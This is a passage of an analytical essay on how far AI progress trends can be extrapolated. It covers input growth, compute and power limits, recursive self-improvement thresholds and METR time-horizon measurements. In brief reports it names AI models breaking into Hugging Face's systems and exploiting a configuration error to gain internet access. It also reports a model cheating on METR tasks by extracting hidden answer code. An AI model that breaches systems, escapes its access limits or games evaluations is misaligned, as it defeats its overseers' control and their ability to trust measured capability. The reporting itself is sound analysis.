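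A more basic objection is that Lindy's law suits things with no natural lifespan, such as a book that people may go on reading for centuries. Each year such a thing survives is a reason to expect it to last longer. But a trend that uses up a limited resource gets closer to its limit each year. Seven more years at a doubling every four months would be 21 doublings, a two-million-fold increase in the length of tasks, and whether that is plausible depends heavily on whether the computers and money for it could exist. Alexander accepts that people know something about these inputs, such as the cost of data centres, so the law applies only partly to AI.

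For the same reason, his demand that critics either present a model or accept Lindy's law does not settle the dispute with Ge and colleagues, who did present one. The better criticism is that their model treats base and reasoning ability as functions of time alone, leaving out the computing power, data and research that went into each, so nothing outside the curve supports the date at which it flattens.

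*METR time horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an outside reason to expect a slowdown. It reports that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Its reason is that spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, can grow much faster than a company's total computing budget only while it is a small part of that budget.

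## Finding what drives a trend and how long it can last

Many steep trends have a limit like the one on reinforcement-learning spending. Progress grows exponentially because people put exponentially growing amounts of money, labour or material into it, and the trend lasts only while those inputs can keep growing. A forecaster who knows how fast each input is growing can estimate when it will run short.

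### The research behind Moore's law

Keeping Moore's law going takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, as Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated. They start from a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If the growth rate stays the same while the number of researchers rises, each researcher must be contributing less to it.

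In the 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues counted researchers by adding up the research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 makers of chip equipment, then dividing it by the average income of American men with a university degree. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, so higher pay alone does not raise the count. The count rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while transistor counts kept doubling about every two years. Research productivity therefore fell by 6.8 percent a year, halving every ten years.

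The factor of 18 depends on which research is counted. Chipmakers also work on other things, and semiconductors fell from 75 percent of Intel's patents in 1970 to 8 percent in 2010. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each company's spending by its share of semiconductor patents, the factor fell to 8. Counting Intel alone raised it to 347, probably because Intel accounted for only 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending in 1971. Research effort increased greatly in every version. Crop research also grew faster than crop yields. American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, while research on them grew between 3-fold and more than 20-fold.

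Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that none of this should surprise anyone, because chips had improved about 32-million-fold and there is no reason the next doubling should take only as much work as the first. That is a fair criticism of economists who assume that steady effort naturally produces steady exponential growth. Forecasters make the same assumption when they extend a trend line without asking what went into it.

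The figures also allow a rough estimate of what would have happened if research had not expanded. Transistor counts grew about 3-million-fold in those 43 years. If progress gets harder as counts rise, at the pace these figures imply, then

growth rate = constant × researchers / (transistor count)^0.19

where the exponent is ln 18 / ln 3,000,000. With the number of researchers fixed at its 1971 level, transistor counts would have doubled about 10 times by 2014 instead of 21 or 22 times, and the doubling time would have lengthened from two years to nearly eight. Chips would still have been improving, with no ceiling in sight. When inputs stop growing, a trend of this kind bends gradually, whereas an S-curve goes flat.

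### How fast AI's inputs are growing

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a review led by an economist at METR, collects the equivalent figures for AI, with estimates for training compute, staff and algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability, so if it triples, the same result takes a third of the compute. The other rows of the table come from Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, which runs to November 2026.

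| Input | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of notable models, since 2010 | 4 to 5 times | 5 to 6 months |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4 times | 6 months |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3 times | 8 months |
| Computing power of the largest data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3 times | 7 months |
| Algorithmic efficiency in the main stage of training | 3 times | 8 months |
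| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Staff at leading AI companies, 2023–2025 | 2 to 3 times | 8 to 12 months |

Some of these numbers are uncertain. Few companies have published the training compute of their models since 2024. Estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency that cover all stages of training range from 3.5 to 10 times a year.

AI progress depends more on growing inputs than Moore's law did. Between 1971 and 2014, the transistor count doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the inputs to AI research, mainly staff and the computing power for experiments, roughly triple every year. Algorithmic efficiency also triples, so it doubles only once for each doubling of effort. Even if efficiency grew tenfold a year, it would double only about twice for each doubling of effort.

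The table also shows training compute and the leading companies' spending growing faster than the supply of chips, which cannot last. It is possible for now because those companies started with a small share of the chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025. If their computing power grew fourfold a year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, their share would rise from a quarter to the whole in about three years. Their growth would have to slow towards that of the chip supply before then, because other companies want chips too.

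### Spending as a share of world output

Most of the growth in chip supply comes from higher spending. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta made over $210 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They expect to invest $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year, much of it in data centres and the chips inside them. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* puts the yearly improvement in hardware at 1.4 times. Multiplying that by the roughly 1.8-fold rise in spending gives 2.5, the growth in computing power that Epoch AI measured. On these figures, nearly two-thirds of the growth comes from spending more and the rest from better chips.

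Suppose spending starts at $725 billion in 2026 and grows by 77 percent a year, a little less than the latest rate. World output is about $120 trillion at market exchange rates, which suit this comparison better than international dollars because companies pay for chips at market prices. The table assumes world output grows by 5 percent a year, including inflation.

| Year | Spending (trillion dollars) | Share of world output |
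|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.7 | 0.6% |
| 2027 | 1.3 | 1.0% |
| 2028 | 2.3 | 1.7% |
| 2029 | 4.0 | 2.9% |
| 2030 | 7.1 | 4.9% |
| 2031 | 12.6 | 8.2% |

Spending would pass 5 percent of world output after about four years and exceed all of it in 2036. If world output were a fifth larger than estimated, spending would pass 5 percent only about four months later. Moore used the same kind of arithmetic in 1995 to conclude that the chip industry's revenue growth had to slow.

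The companies' own income may hold them back before the 5 percent mark, which is arbitrary. In the first nine months of 2026, the four invested $497 billion, while their operations brought in $498 billion in cash, according to the Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). A year earlier, they had invested only 64 percent of their operating cash. Investment could grow by 93 percent while operating cash grew by 24 percent because the companies had cash to spare, but they have now used up that margin. If both rates continued for another year, investment over the same nine months would exceed operating cash by about $340 billion.

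The companies can and do borrow. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that the four and the software company Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the same nine months. It also cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-centre operators could invest up to $1,163 billion in 2027. If that covers the same four companies, their investment would grow by about 60 percent from 2026, already below the 77 percent in the table. Shareholders are less patient than lenders, and big technology companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after the third-quarter results, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

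If spending on chips stopped growing, the same money would still buy better chips every year, so the computing power sold would grow 1.4-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. Its doubling time would lengthen from 9 months to about 25.

### Power, chips and data

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2024) examined four physical limits that could stop training compute from growing fourfold a year: electric power, chip production, data, and latency (the unavoidable delays as signals pass through a computation). It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. The Decoder describes this as 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 and names power and chips as the biggest obstacles.

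Power may be the tighter of these two. In April 2025 Epoch AI projected that, if trends continued, the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts, about as much power as nine large nuclear reactors produce. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports that companies could probably find the chips and the money but might not find the power. Epoch AI's *Power Demands of Frontier AI Training*, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, projects that the largest training runs of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. The 2024 study estimated that a single location could supply 1 to 5. The two ranges suggest that developers will have to spread the largest runs over several sites, for which the 2024 study gave a limit of 2 to 45 gigawatts.

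Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned 2026 investment by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Cunningham and colleagues, citing The Economist, report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth over three years. That $85 billion is only about 12 percent of what the four companies expect to invest in 2026 alone, so opposition would have to grow considerably to slow the trend.

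Chip production has its own bottlenecks, such as advanced packaging, which connects several dies and their memory. These restrict supply until manufacturers build more factories. Like the wavelength of light in chip printing, they limit what current equipment can do but may not limit the trend.

The evidence is poorest for data. AI companies publish almost nothing about what they spend on it. Cunningham and colleagues cite one view that most algorithmic progress comes from better data, in which case a data shortage would also slow algorithmic progress. They cite another view that better algorithms mostly let developers get more out of the data they have. They think filtering the text used in early training gives a one-time gain. Later training relies on tasks that people or AI systems design, and companies may be able to keep producing more of those.

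### Published estimates of a slowdown

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) forecasts that compute, investment, data, hardware and energy will keep growing exponentially to 2030. It lists three things that could most plausibly break the trend: a change in how society treats AI (through investors' mood or tight regulation), shortages of chips or energy, and automation of AI research, which would speed up the trend.

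A slowdown in compute would affect capability in two ways, as Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, show. Companies would have less compute to train each model. They would also have less for experiments, which in their model are what produces better algorithms. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, then

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

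so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. The 50 percent time horizon would then reach one month in 2033 instead of 2029, and the 80 percent time horizon would reach one month seven years later than it otherwise would. More difficult milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after compute growth slows.

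They tested part of the model on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share a recipe but differ in size. The logarithm of the horizon rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, but levelled off slightly at the highest levels of compute. The levelling shrank when they allowed for the largest models having too little training data for their size.

The strict proportion between compute and the horizon is less convincing after the past two years. The horizon's doubling time has roughly halved since 2024, yet growth in the computing power of chips sold has slowed since a surge in 2023. Something besides total compute must have sped up progress. Reinforcement learning is a likely candidate, because companies moved more of their compute into it.

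The philosopher Toby Ord expects this source of growth to fade. *How well does RL scale?* (Ord, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning gives poor returns on compute and that most of its benefit comes from letting models think for longer, which makes every use more expensive. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, from February 2026, he estimated that compute for reinforcement learning could grow about tenfold before it equalled the compute for earlier training, and that companies could afford another tenfold after that. He therefore forecast "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He also warned that time horizons may keep rising for a while because they leave out the cost of running the models. Events so far are consistent with his timing, but the main test of the forecast will come from 2027 onward.

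*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* answers that progress would remain fast even if AI investment stopped growing as a share of the economy. Better algorithms would still multiply effective compute by 3 each year and better hardware by 1.4, which together give a tenfold gain every 1.6 years. This assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate without the growth in staff and experiments that has accompanied past improvements. If each doubling of research inputs yields one doubling of efficiency, and inputs grow only 1.4-fold a year through better hardware, algorithms would eventually improve 1.4-fold a year as well. A tenfold gain would then take 3.4 years, which is still fast by the standards of most technologies but less than half the pace the reply expects.

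### When AI speeds up AI research

AI could supply the missing research effort. Cunningham and colleagues collect figures from the laboratories. Anthropic's staff estimated in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. The company also reported that each engineer merged roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared the model's research decisions with those of human researchers, the model's were better 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for models from 2025. In July, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute spent running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

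None of these figures measures the speed of AI progress. Lines of code are an input to research, people are poor judges of their own productivity, and the OpenAI figure shows how much the company uses its models but not how much it gains from them. METR's very rough estimate that development at Anthropic has doubled in speed comes closer, though outsiders cannot check it.

Faster research can also fall short of a process that keeps accelerating by itself. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue even if staff, compute and other outside inputs stopped growing. This requires three factors to multiply to more than 1:

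(growth of algorithmic efficiency / growth of research inputs) × (extra research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of efficiency) > 1

The first factor is about 1, since both quantities triple each year. The last is about 6.5, because the ECI rises by roughly 6.5 points each time effective compute multiplies by 2.7 (one unit on the natural log scale). The remaining factor must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15 percent to reach that threshold.

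To estimate the actual gain, they compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025 that scores 16 points lower and had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If productivity has since quadrupled, the gain per point is 4^(1/16), or about 9 percent. For the gain to be 15 percent per point, productivity would have had to rise ninefold. They think even a fourfold rise is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or 2 to 4 percent per point.

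The conclusion that the feedback is too weak depends heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, and research inputs still triple, the first factor is 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. But OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests that research inputs have recently grown faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues call their calibration very rough and think the gain per point is rising. The calibration is much better evidence that the feedback is probably not yet strong enough than it is for any date when it will be.

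A feedback loop below the threshold can still steepen the trend. With a gain of 9 percent per point, the three factors multiply to about 0.6. In the same model, once growth settles, feedback of that strength multiplies the effect of growing inputs by at least 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5. Progress could be more than twice as fast as without AI's help and still slow down when spending slows. So an upward bend in a capability chart is poor evidence that AI progress no longer needs outside inputs.

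The loop could also weaken as it runs. Suppose that training a model takes two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute to zero, the total would only halve, and the gains would then stop. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", since AI does best at tasks whose results a computer can check quickly. Some algorithms may also work well only with more training compute, so automated researchers would still have to wait for data centres.

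### Pauses and other decisions

People can also decide to slow a trend down or keep it going. Parents ended the population trend of 1960 by deciding to have fewer children, while chipmakers used roadmaps to coordinate their efforts to keep a trend going. In 2026 OpenAI twice stopped training its most capable models for safety reasons.

The first pause lasted two weeks in August, after OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* reports that the company kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, while smaller-scale training continued. The second pause followed in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul, discloses flaw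 in* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and disclosed this on 23 October. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that this pause lasted 11 days.

Together the two pauses lasted about 25 days. If a company's time horizon doubles every four months, losing 25 days leaves it about 13 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, a difference too small for METR's measurements to detect. A pause of this kind delays the trend slightly but doesn't change its slope.

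The safeguards that came with the pauses may cause a longer delay than the pauses themselves. Profile reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring its most capable models adds about 20 percent to the compute they use. If that applied to all of a company's compute, and its compute grew 2.5-fold a year, monitoring would set the company back by about two and a half months. This delay, too, would happen only once, unless monitoring's share of compute kept rising.

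A pause would have to last much longer to show on the charts. After a year without progress, the horizon would be three doublings, or a factor of eight, below the trend. Even then, one company's pause might not show, because METR's trend follows the best models from any developer and competitors would continue. Only a decision that bound all the leading companies, such as a law or an agreement between governments, could be expected to slow the trend.

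## Judging the extrapolation of AI progress, step by step

The past trends suggest six things to check before extending a line on an AI chart:

1. The measure stays the same and keeps working. After 2004, chip progress continued if one counted transistors and stopped if one counted clock speed.
2. The record is long enough to fix the slope. Moore had only six years of data, and a typical ten-year forecast from such a record is off by a factor of about five.
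3. Other curves that fit the past equally well give a similar answer for the date in question. For world output they did not.
4. Earlier forecasts made in the same way came out roughly right on data that the forecaster had not seen.
5. The forecaster can name what drives the trend, and each driver has room to grow until the forecast date. Clock speeds failed this test because engineers could not keep lowering the voltage.
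6. The forecast looks less far ahead than the record looks back.

An extrapolation can pass most of these tests and still fail. Von Foerster's population formula was based on two thousand years of data and made good forecasts for another thirty, but it failed when birth rates fell.

### METR's series and its three slopes

People extrapolate METR's time horizon more often than any other AI measure. The table shows selected time horizons at 50 percent success, measured on the 228 tasks in METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite. The values up to Claude Opus 4.5 predate a March 2026 correction.

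| Model | Released | Horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 3.6 minutes | 1.6–7.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
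| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the reliable range |

In August 2026 the early version of Claude Mythos, which METR had added in May, was still the newest model on METR's chart.

The doubling time depends on where the fit begins. In January 2026 METR calculated a doubling time of 196 days using data since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. It gave a 95 percent interval only for the 131-day figure, from 107 to 161 days. The periods overlap, so the three estimates are not independent. All of them include the fast growth since 2024, and the slower years before 2023 lengthen only the first.

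Claude Opus 4.6 came out after METR had made these fits. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 200-fold in 35 months, or one doubling every 138 days, which is close to the figure for the period since 2023.

The choice of tasks affects the slope considerably. On METR's earlier suite of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, compared with 131 on the new one. The new tasks lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5, and both changes made the line steeper. ErnestScribbler found that the treatment of human completion times matters much less. The March correction also matters little. A 20 percent cut in the newest horizons removes about a third of a doubling from the eight or so since 2024, which would lengthen the doubling time from 89 days to about 92.

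One possible bias in the slope, from errors in estimated task lengths, is harder to dismiss. METR has human timings for only five of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, and researchers estimated the rest. In a note on the method's limits, METR's Thomas Kwa passes on a colleague's warning that a systematic error in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

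### Where the chart stops measuring

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the model fails. Its suite has no task longer than 30 hours, and the best models now complete many of the longest ones. METR therefore calls any estimate above 16 hours unreliable. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, cites the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which has an interval of 5 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 89 days, task length would take eleven months to grow from 5 to 66 hours.

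An analysis METR published after the March correction shows how sensitive the newest results have become. Before the correction, a mistaken penalty in METR's method made every model's success curve too flat. For a strong model, a flatter curve crosses the 50 percent line at a longer task length, so the mistake inflated recent horizons by up to a quarter.

Occasional failures on easy tasks have a similar effect. When the analyst counted every attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 at tasks under 15 minutes as a success, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The horizon fell despite the better record because the fitted curve could drop more steeply without those failures.

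Leaving out the public tasks, about 15 percent of the suite, cuts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop comes from a few machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and the analyst thinks the high scores are legitimate. But an estimate that changes by 40 percent because of a few tasks is too imprecise to show whether progress sped up over two or three months.

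The human times are noisy too, with about 80 percent of the researchers' estimates falling within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates in a noisy list are probably too high, and correcting for this might lower the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40 percent. ErnestScribbler found that METR errs in the other direction by ignoring people who tried a task and failed. Counting their attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

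Models can also get a high score by cheating. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. An evaluator can count such an attempt as a failure or a success, or leave it out, and METR reported that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated these attempts. Forecasters therefore have no single horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol to add to the chart.

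METR has since begun using other kinds of tests. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. METR's November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks to the time-horizon suite. Newsroom America reports that some abilities kept improving exponentially, while models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

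Some problems would remain even with perfect measurements. Kwa warns that horizons differ between kinds of work by orders of magnitude. They are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes. He also considers a horizon of several years poorly defined. A three-year project normally involves other people, but none of METR's tasks do, so it is unclear whether a model with a three-year horizon could complete such a project alone or would need a manager's feedback.

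Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further, arguing that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, biased sample of its peers. Both are good reasons to distrust a claim like "this model can do 12 hours of work". They are weaker reasons to distrust the trend's slope, because a bias that stays the same from year to year moves the whole line up or down without changing its steepness.

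However, the bias may be growing. Kwa notes that developers can use any automatically graded task for reinforcement learning. Models therefore get intensive practice at the kind of work that METR finds easiest to score, and their horizons could lengthen faster on the benchmark than in ordinary jobs.

### Why other measures grow at different rates

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year since late 2024, with no clear change of pace. Naam uses the rule of thumb that about five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, which implies a doubling every 114 to 130 days. That is slower than METR's trend since 2024 and close to its trend since 2023. The two measures could differ because the ECI averages over many kinds of test, while METR's suite is mostly software, where reinforcement learning has helped most.

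Anthropic's version of the index shows a sharper change. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's November report, which found that the company's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought the true overall speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3.

Part of the disagreement comes from which models each index includes. The ECI follows the best public models from all companies, whereas METR also counted models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule out that interpretation. Naam adds that much of the visible acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its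 competitors, which can happen without the best models overall improving any faster.

The cause is also in dispute. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that about 80 percent of the current acceleration comes from using AI in research, and is confident that faster growth in computing power was not responsible. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Outsiders cannot settle this while Anthropic withholds the evidence. METR warned that the index covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. It also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast, and that the figure could prove too low if AI takes over more of the research.

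OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks show how the choice of success rate can change the growth rate. From March to October 2026, OpenAI's agents improved from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. METR's logistic curve can turn these pairs into rough horizons if one places each group at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale. The 80 percent horizon then follows from

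80% horizon = 50% horizon × (1/4)^(1/β)

where β is the slope of the curve.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope β | 1.0 | 0.66 | |
| 50 percent horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80 percent horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The 50 percent horizon doubled about every five months, but the 80 percent horizon barely moved, because the agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones. Naam's argument that real work lags increasingly behind the benchmarks concerns the 80 percent success level. At the 50 percent level, the horizon in the same company's data grew at a rate between METR's slow and fast trends. These horizons are approximate because they come from only two groups of tasks at two dates, and the 80 percent figures depend on extending the curve below two hours.

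Progress also varied by type of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 percent of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. The average success rate across such tasks can rise because agents improve or because researchers give them a different mix of tasks.

### Extending the line to the end of 2027

Claude Opus 4.6 came out 694 days before the end of 2027. If its horizon was 12 hours and the horizon doubles every 131 days, there is time for 694/131 = 5.3 doublings, and 12 × 2^5.3 is about 470 hours, or nearly three working months of 167 hours each. The table gives the same calculation for all three trends.

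| Trend since | Doubling time | 20 November 2026 | End of 2027 | Reaches one working month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 33 hours | 140 hours | February 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 55 hours | 470 hours | June 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 110 hours | 2,700 hours | January 2027 |

The forecasts for the end of 2027 range from less than one month of work to about sixteen months, a factor of 20, but the forecast dates for reaching a one-month horizon differ by only 13 months. As with Moore's law, extrapolating a steep trend gives a much better idea of when a given level will be reached than of what the level will be on a given date.

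By November 2026 the three lines already differed by more than a factor of three, but all were above 16 hours, the longest time horizon that the Time Horizon 1.1 suite can measure reliably. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's index to estimate indirectly that the best available models had time horizons of 30 to 40 hours. If that estimate is for 50 percent success, it is closest to the slowest line.

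The forecasts also depend on the starting point. If they start from the 7 hours 11 minutes that Claude Opus 4.6 scored on private tasks, every forecast falls by 40 percent. The one-month horizon then arrives about two months later on the fastest trend and about five months later on the slowest.

Farmer and Lafond's error formula gives a range for these forecasts. For a forecast τ = 1.9 years ahead, the term τ + τ²/m is 3.7 with m = 2 years of data and 2.4 with m = 7. After the correction for correlated shocks, the typical error is 2.7 times the typical yearly shock with two years of data and 2.1 times with seven.

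The size of a yearly shock is the hardest part to estimate. Farmer and Lafond's allowance for this uncertainty requires at least four yearly changes, so it can't be used with a two-year record. Their rule of thumb, which links larger shocks to faster improvement, gives a shock of about 1.0 in logarithms for a quantity that doubles every 196 days. That rate of improvement is well beyond most of their data. Transistor costs, among the fastest to fall, improved by 0.50 a year, whereas the horizon grew by 1.3. But METR's series is very uneven. The two versions of GPT-4 from 2023 have almost the same horizon, and the best horizon then grew about 17-fold in the next 15 months.

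With a shock of 1.0 for both records, the results are:

| Record | Middle forecast for the end of 2027 | Typical error | Two-thirds range | The same error in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven years, doubling every 196 days | 140 hours | factor of 8.5 | 16 to 1,200 hours | 20 months |
| Two years, doubling every 89 days | 2,700 hours | factor of 14 | 190 to 39,000 hours | 11 months |

If shocks grow with the slope, as the rule of thumb implies, the figure for the two-year trend is 2.2. The range then runs from 8 to 900,000 hours, which is too wide to be useful as a forecast. Even the narrower ranges treat the starting horizon as exact.

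The two ranges in the table overlap between 190 and 1,200 hours, or roughly one to seven working months. The trend since 2023 gives 470 hours, which is inside the overlap, and the ECI's steady rise gives a similar figure. A forecaster with no strong reason to prefer one period would do better to quote the overlap than a single number, and to add that it applies to succeeding half the time on well-specified software tasks.

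### Forecasts that have already come due

In September 2025 the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser extended METR's trend in a blog post, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, and forecast that models would work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. At 50 percent success, Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February and Claude Mythos reached at least 16 in April, so by that standard the forecast was right and a little cautious. At 80 percent success, Naam gives about four hours for Claude Mythos, so the forecast would count as a miss. METR's horizon also measures how long a task takes a human, while Schrittwieser's wording could mean that the AI itself works for eight hours.

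*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, forecast faster growth than METR's trend. Commenters in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, checked it that August. The scenario's curve put the 80 percent horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, but GPT-5 had reached only 25 minutes. The scenario also had the best model scoring 85 percent on SWE-bench, a software benchmark, by the end of August, but the actual score was about 75. One commenter doubted that any model that year would have a horizon eight times as long as GPT-5's. The commenter was right, since even Claude Opus 4.6 reached only about 70 minutes in February 2026. Claude Mythos reached four hours about four months after the scenario's date, so the forecast was only slightly early, even though it was far too high for the end of 2025.

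Other forecasters underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier contests, gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI specialists gave it 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. One outcome is not enough to show that a probability of 8.6 percent was wrong, but later forecasts were also too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published on Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra judged that the software forecasts she had made for 2026 about a month earlier were much too conservative. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

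| Forecast | Made | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025: 2.3 to 8.6 percent | 2022 | Happened in July 2025 |
| METR's 207-day trend: 3 to 4.5 hours by February 2026 | March 2025 | About 12 hours, so far too low |
| *AI 2027*: four hours at 80 percent success by the end of 2025 | April 2025 | Reached about four months late |
| Schrittwieser: a full working day by mid-2026 | September 2025 | Reached early at 50 percent success, not at 80 |
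| Wharton S-curve: a ceiling of a few hours | Early 2026 | Exceeded by February 2026 |
| METR's 89-day trend: 9.4 hours by February 2026 | January 2026 | About 12 hours, so slightly too low |
| Greenblatt: research speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 | Before METR's report | METR estimates a total speed-up of about 2, mostly from AI |

Extrapolation did better than judgement in this small set, and the steeper extrapolations did better than the flatter ones. Like the famous cases of the past, these forecasts are not a random sample. Most of the low guesses were also low for the same reason. Growth sped up in 2024, and people who relied on the earlier record missed it. Those guesses are good evidence that the slope rose once, but little evidence about whether it will rise again. None of the trend extrapolations in the table went more than about a year ahead.

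Forecasts that are not yet due have moved a long way on very little public evidence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), from the group behind *AI 2027*, forecast when an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, put a 50 percent chance on this happening before 2029. After METR's November report, all of them expected it in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They calculate that AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of their original scenario, although the time horizons it predicted had arrived late. They may be right, but a sceptic quoted in Mother Jones complains that METR's report "is missing too much", and Cotra agrees that the debate needs far more concrete evidence.

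### A verdict for each test

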